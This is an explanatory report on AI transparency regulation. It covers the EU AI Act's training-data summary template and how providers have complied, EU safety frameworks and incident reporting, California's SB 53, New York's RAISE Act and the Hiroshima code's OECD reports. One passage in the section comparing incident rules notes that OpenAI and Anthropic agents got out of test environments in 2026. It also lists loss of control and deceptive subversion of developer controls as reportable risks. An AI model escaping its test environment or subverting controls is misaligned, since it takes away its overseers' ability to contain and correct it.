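Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. Under recital 107, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise their rights. It should also be "generally comprehensive" instead of technically detailed, and should respect trade secrets. These aims conflict because a novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs the technical detail that the recital rules out.

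Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025. The template covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It excludes documents that a model looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

### The template field by field

| Part of the form | What the provider must give | What it may leave out |
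|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider, EU representative, model version, any earlier model it builds on, date of EU release | Nothing |
| Types and size of data | Text, images, audio, video or other; a size band for each; kinds of content; languages; date of the newest data | Exact amounts and the share from each source |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
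| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which types of data | Who the rightsholders are and which works they licensed |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known; a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
| Scraped websites | Names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers; period of collection; kinds of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The remaining domains; individual pages and works |
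| User data | Whether it used conversations with the model or data from its other services, and which services | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Whether it generated any; names of the marketed models that produced it; some information on other models it used | Amounts |
| Other sources | A description, for example of books it scanned or data that people labelled | Names and amounts |
| Processing | How it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content | Details of its filters |

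The size bands are very wide. For text, a provider chooses between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The hypothetical model from the section on counting compute, with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, would fall in the middle band. An outsider who knew its parameter count and applied the 6 · P · D formula to that band would get a compute estimate anywhere from 1.2 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The top band has no upper limit, and large developers have already reached it. Maynard compared 11 models in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* and found that SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, was in the top band with GPT-5.5.

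A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text therefore has to name only datasets above 300 billion tokens. It could describe a collection of two million novels in general terms, because at 130,000 tokens per novel the collection would total 260 billion tokens.

The 10% rule for websites would reveal much more. A company that scraped 10 million domains would have to list a million of them, ranked by how much content it took. A small or medium-sized company may list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a start-up that scraped the same 10 million would have to list only 1,000 of them, or 0.01%. The rule applies only to a provider's own crawling. Pages it got from Common Crawl, the public web archive, count as a public dataset. The provider has to name and link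 to that dataset but doesn't have to list its domains.

The European Commission varied the level of detail by source to protect trade secrets. It asks for little about licensed data, reasoning that the rightsholders signed the agreements and know what is in them. That is true of publishers but less so of writers, whose publishers may have signed without telling them. The Commission also decided against requiring the exact mix of sources, which would show how a provider curates its data, or a list of individual works, which in its view would go beyond a "summary". Instead, it recommends but does not require that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped and used protected content from a particular domain.

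### Where and when the summary must appear

A provider must publish the summary by the time it places the model on the EU market. It should post it in a clearly visible place on its official website and alongside the model wherever it distributes the model publicly, such as on Hugging Face. If it trains the model on further data that changes the summary's contents, it should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. One summary may cover several models only if their summaries would be identical.

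Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish the summary. They may leave gaps where they cannot recover the information with reasonable effort, but they must state and justify each gap. There is no official register of summaries, so a reader has to search each company's website.

### How providers have complied

Compliance began slowly. OpenAI described GPT-5's training data in a single sentence when it released the model in August 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller, quoted that sentence beside short passages from Google and Mistral and found that none came close to what the template requires.

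*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries by January 2026, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. It also found a similar document from Microsoft. Mistral had not replied to the news outlet Euractiv, while Google and OpenAI had told it that they were still working to understand the requirements. That explanation is not very convincing, since much smaller organisations had already completed the same form. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published nothing using the template.

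The position had changed by August, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, found 39 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, and thought another 20 were missing. In a later count, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The share that the lab could find barely changed, from about 66% in August to about 63% in the later count, though these figures are rough because one summary can cover several models. Some of the new summaries were early, including Microsoft's for Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023 and did not need one until August 2027.

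The lab lists recent models from IBM and Writer among those that lack a summary, though it calls its judgment of which models need one preliminary. These two companies scored highest on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a company can apparently be open in general without publishing the summary that EU law requires.

The AI Office at first relied on persuasion. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August as "very cooperative". Mondaq reports that the Office then sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined its informal talks. Under the Commission's notice, the Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly and can request corrections, but it will not check whether a provider used particular works.

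### How the lab grades a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues divided the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives a contact address and whether that address leads to someone specific. An evaluator gives each answer one point, half a point or none, and a second person checks the scores. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*. The results produce one grade for transparency, meaning whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and another for usefulness, meaning whether readers can find and understand it. Scores of 50 to 59% earn a C and 40 to 49% a D+.

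In August, the average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Of the 64 summaries graded in the later count, 46 have a C or C+ for transparency, and 27 have a D+ or worse for usefulness. Only ten have at least a B+ for both, and they come from Pleias, the Swiss AI initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria AI, Hugging Face and Domyn, none of which is among the largest developers.

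The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* also gives scores for each part of the form. The table shows the transparency score first and the usefulness score second, in per cent.

| Model | Overall | Public datasets | Scraped data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus v1.5 (Swiss AI initiative) | 86 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 66 / 47 | 46 / 7 | 73 / 24 |
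| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60 / 53 | 6 / 0 | 61 / 39 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 58 / 49 | 41 / 44 | 69 / 24 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 57 / 51 | 7 / 0 | 62 / 39 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 54 / 58 | 47 / 44 | 40 / 39 |

A summary can lose points in this grading without breaching the Act, because the lab chose the weights by judgment and treats optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that volunteer more. A high grade doesn't show that a summary is true, since evaluators assume an answer is correct unless something in the document contradicts it. Providers with simple data also have an easier task. Bria scored well partly because it trains only on licensed data, and the form has very few questions about such data.

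### What the summaries leave out

The most damaging omission is the list of scraped websites, which the template requires. In August the lab found no provider that had supplied one. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary did not identify any of the domains the company had scraped.

Most providers acknowledge using Common Crawl but don't identify the version. The archive comes out in dated releases, and website owners can look up whether a given release includes their pages. Without the date, they don't know which release to check. Even a match would show only that the provider could have used the pages.

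Some companies, including Mistral, have not named their crawlers. A site owner needs a crawler's name to block it through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should not access. Anthropic does name its crawler, ClaudeBot, but it treats a block as a signal to exclude only the site's future material, not pages it has already collected.

Vague wording is a problem even when a provider has filled in the field. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it did. In its document for Phi-4, it answered a question about the use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok does not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

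Google published one summary for what it called the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", although it sees significant differences in how it trained those models. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and those summaries often differ in important ways. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol may not need a separate summary if OpenAI built it from Luna, but outsiders do not know whether it did.

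### What a publisher can learn from OpenAI

A publisher of chemistry journals that wants to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on its articles must first find the summary. OpenAI links to it from a general help page about the AI Act, not from the model's own documentation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes public datasets that include "scientific and technical content" in many languages, and reports that OpenAI removed duplicates and filtered the data for quality and safety. The size band for text is more than 10 trillion tokens. According to Maynard, OpenAI also confirms that it trained on user data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, so the publisher has a reason to check whether its editors paste unpublished manuscripts into ChatGPT.

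OpenAI also states that it takes steps to apply opt-out signals to public web datasets, including robots.txt instructions to its crawler, GPTBot. If the publisher's server logs show GPTBot downloading articles after the publisher had blocked it, the publisher has evidence for a complaint. That evidence comes from the publisher's own logs, and the summary adds only OpenAI's statement of what it does.

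The publisher cannot tell from the summary whether OpenAI used its website, let alone a particular article. Even a complete list of domains would not show whether OpenAI used an article, because chemists post copies of their papers on university sites, and a third party may have gathered those copies into a dataset. The publisher also cannot tell whether anything has changed for the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the smaller public datasets in exactly the same words.

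The next step would be to ask OpenAI directly whether it scraped the publisher's domain. OpenAI has no duty under the template to answer.

### What copyright enforcement needs

EU copyright law allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving its rights. For material on the public web, the opt-out can be machine-readable. A publisher relying on such an opt-out would have to show that the developer copied its articles and that the opt-out was already in place when it did. To show this, the publisher needs to know which works the developer copied, when, and from where. Under the template, developers report only the overall period in which their crawlers ran, which may cover several years.

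Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, calls the summary rightsholders' only routine source of information on whether a developer respected their opt-outs. He argues that its content suits regulatory oversight better than the needs of the people who would act on it. It is easier to accept that the summary serves those people poorly than that it suits oversight. The AI Office can already request the much fuller technical file, and it does not examine individual works, so the summary adds little to what it knows about a model. Kochetkov also analysed 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents from 2019 to 2026 and found none that created a general duty to credit authors whose works a developer used for training.

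*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy: Three Disclosure Fallacies* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that lawmakers overlook three gaps. The first is between the goals of a disclosure rule and the information it requires, the second is between what the rule requires and what is enforced, and the third is between publishing information and changing what developers do.

On the first gap, Shen and colleagues match each goal to the minimum disclosure that would serve it. A consumer who wants to avoid products trained on personal data needs only a general statement. A copyright holder needs to be able to submit a work and be told whether it is in the training data, which they call membership access. No law they examined requires this. The GPT-5.5 example supports them, although part of the problem there is incomplete answers rather than the form's design. A publisher whose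 articles appear mainly on its own website would learn a good deal from the list of domains that the template already requires, but for a novelist whose book circulates in other people's datasets, the gap is as wide as Shen and colleagues describe.

American food labels, a common model for AI disclosure, illustrate the enforcement gap. In random samples taken in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's training-data law, AB 2013, seems likely to have the same problem because it names no enforcement agency and caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation.

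The EU has a better design, with a fixed form, a responsible regulator and much larger fines, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge the difference. The rush of summaries before August 2026 suggests that the threat of fines gets companies to publish something, but it has done less to improve quality. Much of what a provider enters is also hard for outsiders to disprove. A model can retain a text without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract an article from GPT-5.5 doesn't show that OpenAI left it out of the training data.

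The third gap is harder to assess so soon, but the incentives are not encouraging. Shen and colleagues argue that because full disclosure can lead to lawsuits, it may be rational for a developer to break a disclosure rule and accept the penalty. This argument is persuasive for California's penalty but weaker for an EU fine that could reach billions of euros. However, developers also have a reason to publish a vague summary, which reduces the risk of both a fine and a lawsuit.

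### The case for a short summary

Developers have legal and practical grounds for keeping the document brief. The Act requires a summary, and recital 107 describes a simple one in narrative form. The largest models train on trillions of tokens from millions of sites, and no member of the public would read a complete inventory. A long form would also burden small companies most. Google's general objections to disclosure, which concern trade secrets and data poisoning, also apply here.

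These arguments justify withholding the exact mix of sources, which the template does not request. They are less convincing as reasons to withhold domain names. Warso and Keller suspect that the large developers all draw on much the same public web, in which case a list of domains would reveal few competitive secrets. Providers could also supply a long list without much difficulty, because crawlers record the sites they visit and the template accepts the list as a downloadable file.

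Membership access might serve both sides better than a longer summary. A developer could answer queries about single works without publishing its whole dataset, and a novelist could find out whether the dataset contains her book. But books quote one another and web pages repeat the same passages, so the developer would have to decide how much overlap counts as a match. Someone with access to the data would also have to check that the developer answered honestly. Shen and colleagues warn that such access is costly to provide and may reveal how a company builds its training data.

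## Risk reports and incident reports for the most capable models

The technical file and the training-data summary mainly record how a provider made a model. Article 55 of the AI Act adds binding duties about the harm a model could do, but only for providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary EU Code of Practice details how to meet these duties.

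### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to assess four risks. A model might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable large-scale cyberattacks, escape human control, or manipulate large populations or important decision-makers. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, which may explain how much the chapter requires.

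| Item | What goes in | Who receives it, and when | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, who is responsible for what | AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of the company's final approval | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Forecasts | When the company expects to reach the next risk tier, with assumptions | AI Office, as part of the framework | No separate duty to publish |
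| Model report | Test results, safeguards, reasons for judging the risk acceptable | AI Office, normally by the release date | A summary, on the same condition as for the framework |
| External evaluation | Independent tests before and after release | AI Office, which gets any available reports with the model report | Whatever the evaluators publish |
| Serious-incident report | Harm, chain of events, the model's role, the company's response | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, within 2 to 15 days | No duty to publish |

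The condition on publication gives companies wide discretion, because each one initially decides whether a summary is necessary. A company may also remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards. It need not summarise the report on a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

### Frameworks and forecasts

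A company uses its framework to set rules for itself before it knows what its next model can do. For each of the four risks, it defines tiers of capability, which must be measurable and include at least one the model has not reached. It then describes the safeguards each tier requires. It may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that understate the model's abilities.

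The three tiers for cyberattacks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are typical. At the second tier, a model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. At the third, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help.

A company whose best model is at the second tier must estimate when it will have one at the third. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company may draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers. This gives the AI Office some warning, and repeatedly wrong estimates would suggest that a company doesn't understand its own progress. The public may learn much less; OpenAI's published tier tables, for example, include no dates.

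Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year and record any failures to follow them, with reasons. The chapter commits them to sending the AI Office only the framework and its updates, so the Office may have to ask for the record of failures.

### The model report

The model report explains why the company thinks a particular model is safe enough to release, and under what conditions that judgment would no longer hold. It must include all relevant test results and compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. The company must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use these to check whether a low score reflects an inability or, say, a badly worded task. The report also covers plans for the model over the next six months and any technical change that matters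 for oversight, such as reasoning that has become harder for people to read.

Companies must send the full report by the day they release the model, unless the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they supply an interim report that includes the justification for release. They can then take up to 15 business days longer, so the Office may see the test results three weeks after the public starts using the model. The chapter does not require companies to wait for approval, but the Office can act after release. According to Wilson Sonsini, it can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

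A company must update the report if its justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

### Outside evaluators

Besides testing a new model themselves, signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate it unless an exception applies, such as when the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or be under its control. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide from the evaluation group METR (Kodama and Chen, 2026), reports that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. Where appropriate, this access includes a version of the model with minimal safeguards, because evaluators who test a model that refuses every dangerous request learn little about what it could do if someone got around the refusals.

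After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model and publish criteria for choosing them. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. These commitments partly meet independent researchers' need for access, which the Act itself does little to address, although the company still chooses among the applicants.

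### Serious incidents in the EU

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so poor monitoring may greatly delay a report.

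The first report covers what happened and what the company has done about it, but the analysis of root causes can come later. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. MLex (2025) reported in November that the Commission had published a template for these reports, which should make them easier to compare.

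### California's SB 53

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, though some provisions start later (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026).

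Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, work with third parties and protect unreleased model weights. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the unredacted text for five years.

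Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries can cover models that the public cannot yet use. All developers above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

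A large developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. By comparison, the maximum EU fine is at least €15 million.

The law also protects employees who report violations or catastrophic risks, and Code signatories promise similar protection for reports to the authorities. This matters because outsiders are unlikely to discover an incident that a company decided not to report.

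### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed negotiated amendments to it on 27 March 2026, and the law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. The amendments replaced a test based on training cost with California's two tiers of developer, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

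The RAISE Act's main duties resemble California's, but Kodama and Chen say it requires a more detailed framework and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Davis Polk adds that developers must file disclosures. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* lists what the public transparency report covers, which includes a model's release date, supported languages and types of output.

New York also gives its regulator more room to develop the rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make rules and enforce the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* listed maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the firm's alert on the amended law, *New York Amends the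 RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, lists a maximum of $1 million per violation.

### The federal challenge to state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the challenge depends on the courts or Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank analysis that runs to June 2026, reports that the government wants a federal law to override the patchwork of state laws.

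A federal law that displaced the state laws might not end the duties they impose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* discusses OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to write SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, into federal law. In the same week, two members of Congress released a draft called the Great American AI Act. As of early December 2026, no federal law had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

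### One developer under all three regimes

From January 2027, a company such as OpenAI will have to satisfy the EU, California and New York at once.

| | EU (Article 55 and the Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Mass-casualty weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Mass-casualty weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes committed autonomously, evading control | Close to California's |
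| Framework | Full text to the AI Office; summary public if necessary | Public, with redactions | Public, in more detail than California's |
| Report on a new model | Full report to the AI Office; summary public if necessary | Public, before deployment | Public |
| First incident notice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation in the more recent account |

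One public framework can cover much of what different jurisdictions require. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, and the document serves as both its California framework and its public summary for the EU. To meet both sets of rules, OpenAI combined their lists of risks. Its definition of loss of control includes conduct from California's list that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. With enough added detail, the document could probably meet New York's requirements too. It can't replace the full framework, which OpenAI must send to the AI Office without redactions.

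The same applies to reports on new models. A single public document could contain the fields the two states require and the summary the EU may require, but the sample outputs and full test results need a separate, confidential report.

Incident reports are much harder to combine. If a model evades its developer's control and someone dies, New York's deadline is 72 hours, the EU's is ten days and California's is usually 15 days. The developer could base all three reports on one investigation, but New York's would be due first and would probably be the least complete.

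Some events are reportable in only one of these places. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights to the AI Office within five days even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's list covers unauthorised access to weights only if it leads to death or injury. California also requires a report if a model deceptively subverts its developer's controls, even when the EU's categories of harm might not apply. It excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception, but such behaviour may be hard to separate from reportable behaviour when agents get out of test environments, as OpenAI and Anthropic agents did in 2026.

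### How the published documents score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 51%, so a large part of the shortfall is not due to gaps in the science. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. However, the standard is demanding for such a young field, and the study assessed what companies had promised, not whether they kept their promises.

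The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose overall results WBUR reported, also covers tests that companies ran. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a B- for frameworks, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while DeepSeek and Mistral received Fs. No company scored above a C+ for risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability tests and outside reviews of a company's flagship models. The experts found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

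Neither study measured legal compliance, so Mistral's F does not show that it broke its commitments under the Code. But the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), compared company practice with the Code in general terms and found that it fell short on independent oversight and measurable thresholds.

### Changes that readers are not told about

Companies can also change their frameworks. The Code requires a changelog that describes how and why a framework changed, and SB 53 requires a company to publish a materially modified framework with a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested how much a reader can learn from such accounts. It traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies, looking for changes that affected what a company had to do, such as a higher threshold or a weaker verb, and checked whether the company's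 own account of the revision mentioned each change.

The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 such changes. The accounts omitted 30% of these changes and described another 34% only in general terms, as when a company said that it had revised a group of commitments without saying how. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. It removed the number and the dates, and said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

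Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The rate of unclear or missing disclosure was 60% for revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for those after, but the two groups contained only three and five revisions, so the difference is weak evidence about the law's effect.

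The figures depend on judgment. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disputes, so no second person coded the changes independently. The models' coding often differed from his on whether an account described a change fully or only in part, but matched it much more closely on whether the account mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable.

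Zhu recommends requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would meet most of this requirement with little effort, and Anthropic already publishes one for many of its revisions, though not for its largest. The AI Office could make its own comparison, since it receives each signatory's updates. Outsiders can compare versions only if the old ones stay available, and Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of the separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53.

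### Developers set their own tests and thresholds

Under all three regimes, a company largely decides where to set its risk tiers, which tests to run and whether the results are good enough. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 therefore provides only "disclosure of intent", although catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks say a company "may consider" steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell when a company has broken a promise. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

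Defenders of this approach can point out that developers know their models best, and that tests written into law would soon be out of date. SB 53 also makes a company's published commitments enforceable. That gives companies a reason to keep their commitments but also to make them vague, and they can revise any they find inconvenient.

The EU has a better answer because the Code limits what companies can choose. Tiers must be measurable, tests must be at least state of the art, and outsiders must normally take part. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents outside participation as a response to the worry that companies are "grading their own homework", but it is only a partial one while outside checks remain uncommon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no standardised external audits of frameworks exist, although there have been individual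 reviews, such as METR's review of an Anthropic risk report.

Harmful manipulation is a good test of whether the AI Office will use its access to unredacted frameworks to question developers. The Code requires measurable tiers and evaluations for this risk, as it does for the other three. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI may be right about the science, since influence campaigns depend heavily on how people use a model. But the AI Office can read the unredacted framework and ask what OpenAI measures, at what level it would withhold a model, and why.

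## The Hiroshima Process code and its company reports

OpenAI and Anthropic must answer the AI Office's questions in Europe, and they also publish reports on their risk management under the voluntary Hiroshima code. The code covers organisations that Article 55 of the AI Act does not, and those that have filed reports include a Japanese telecoms company, the Paris transport operator and a Korean school.

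### How the G7 agreed on a code

At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, G7 leaders told their ministers to hold talks on generative AI before the end of the year. They suggested topics such as copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for companies from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The code for AI developers was ready by 30 October, along with a less detailed set of principles for the same group. Principles for everyone involved in AI followed in December.

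Five months is quick for an international agreement, and it probably helped that the code leaves the hardest choices for later. It offers companies guidance to follow while governments develop more lasting rules. In brief, its eleven actions are to:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including through independent testing;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
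3. publish what systems can do, their limits and their suitable uses;
4. share information and report incidents;
5. adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management;
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders;
7. develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks;
8. prioritise research on reducing risks;
9. prioritise systems that address global problems such as climate change and disease;
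10. help to develop and adopt international technical standards;
11. manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property.

### What companies should disclose under the code

Action 3 calls for a transparency report on every significant new release. In the copy of the code archived by AGORA, the suggested contents are tests for safety, security, societal and human-rights risks, limitations that affect how people should use the system, likely effects such as bias or loss of privacy, and the results of red-teaming. Users should be able to understand the report. The code does not specify which tests to run or how much detail to publish, so a two-page summary and a 200-page technical document could both qualify.

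Under Action 4, companies should share information about evaluation results, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They should share it with one another and, where appropriate, with governments, academics, civil society and the public, while protecting intellectual property. But the code does not define an incident, set a deadline or name an authority to receive reports. A company that waited six months to tell a few competitors about a serious failure could plausibly claim to have followed the code.

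Under Action 5, companies should disclose how they govern AI and manage its risks, including their privacy policies on personal data, user prompts and outputs. California's SB 53 requires similar disclosures from large developers and penalizes breaches.

The code does not mention training compute or model size. It tells companies to manage AI's environmental impact but not to report how much energy a model used. It also does not ask them to publish the sources of their training data. Under Action 1, developers should try to make their datasets traceable, and Action 11 lists transparency as one possible way to manage data quality. A company could therefore keep excellent internal records of its data without telling the public anything about them.

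### The OECD questionnaire

The G7 promised in the code to develop ways to monitor whether companies follow it, and in 2024 it asked the OECD to design one. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process reporting*. The OECD launched the first version in February 2025.

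That version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections, and most of the questions were followed by an empty text box. Some boxes covered several questions at once, so a company could answer one part and ignore the rest. One covered risk metrics, channels for reporting incidents and rewards for people who disclose them. The OECD went further than the code by asking whether the organisation provides information about the sources of its training data, but it did not ask what those sources were or include any question about training compute.

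Unlike the transparency report described in Action 3, a completed questionnaire usually covers a whole organisation rather than one new model, and the company only has to say whether it publishes documents on its systems and what they contain.

Organisations submit their answers to the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework online, and the OECD invites them to update their reports every year. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that completing the report takes three to four hours. That seems optimistic for a large company, since several Japanese firms have described the internal coordination as a significant challenge.

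The OECD publishes each report in full under the reporting organisation's name and states that it does not review, screen or verify the contents. Participants can receive recognition under a HAIP brand, but this does not certify that they follow the code. The first questionnaire, though, ended with a box where the organisation confirmed that its answers were accurate and truthful.

Organisations must leave out confidential information, because everything they submit becomes public. The reports therefore can't contain details that a company might give a regulator in private, such as unredacted test results.

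### The first 25 reports

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and a submission from the Indian company Infosys brought the total to 25 in December. Japanese organisations filed nine, American organisations seven, Canadian and German organisations two each, and organisations from Denmark, India, Israel, Romania and South Korea one each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all filed. Three organisations with fewer than ten employees also filed, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

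Meta and Mistral AI did not file reports, although both belonged to the 17-member task force that helped design the questionnaire. Fewer than half of the task force's members had reported when Bogen and colleagues did their study. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer filed a report.

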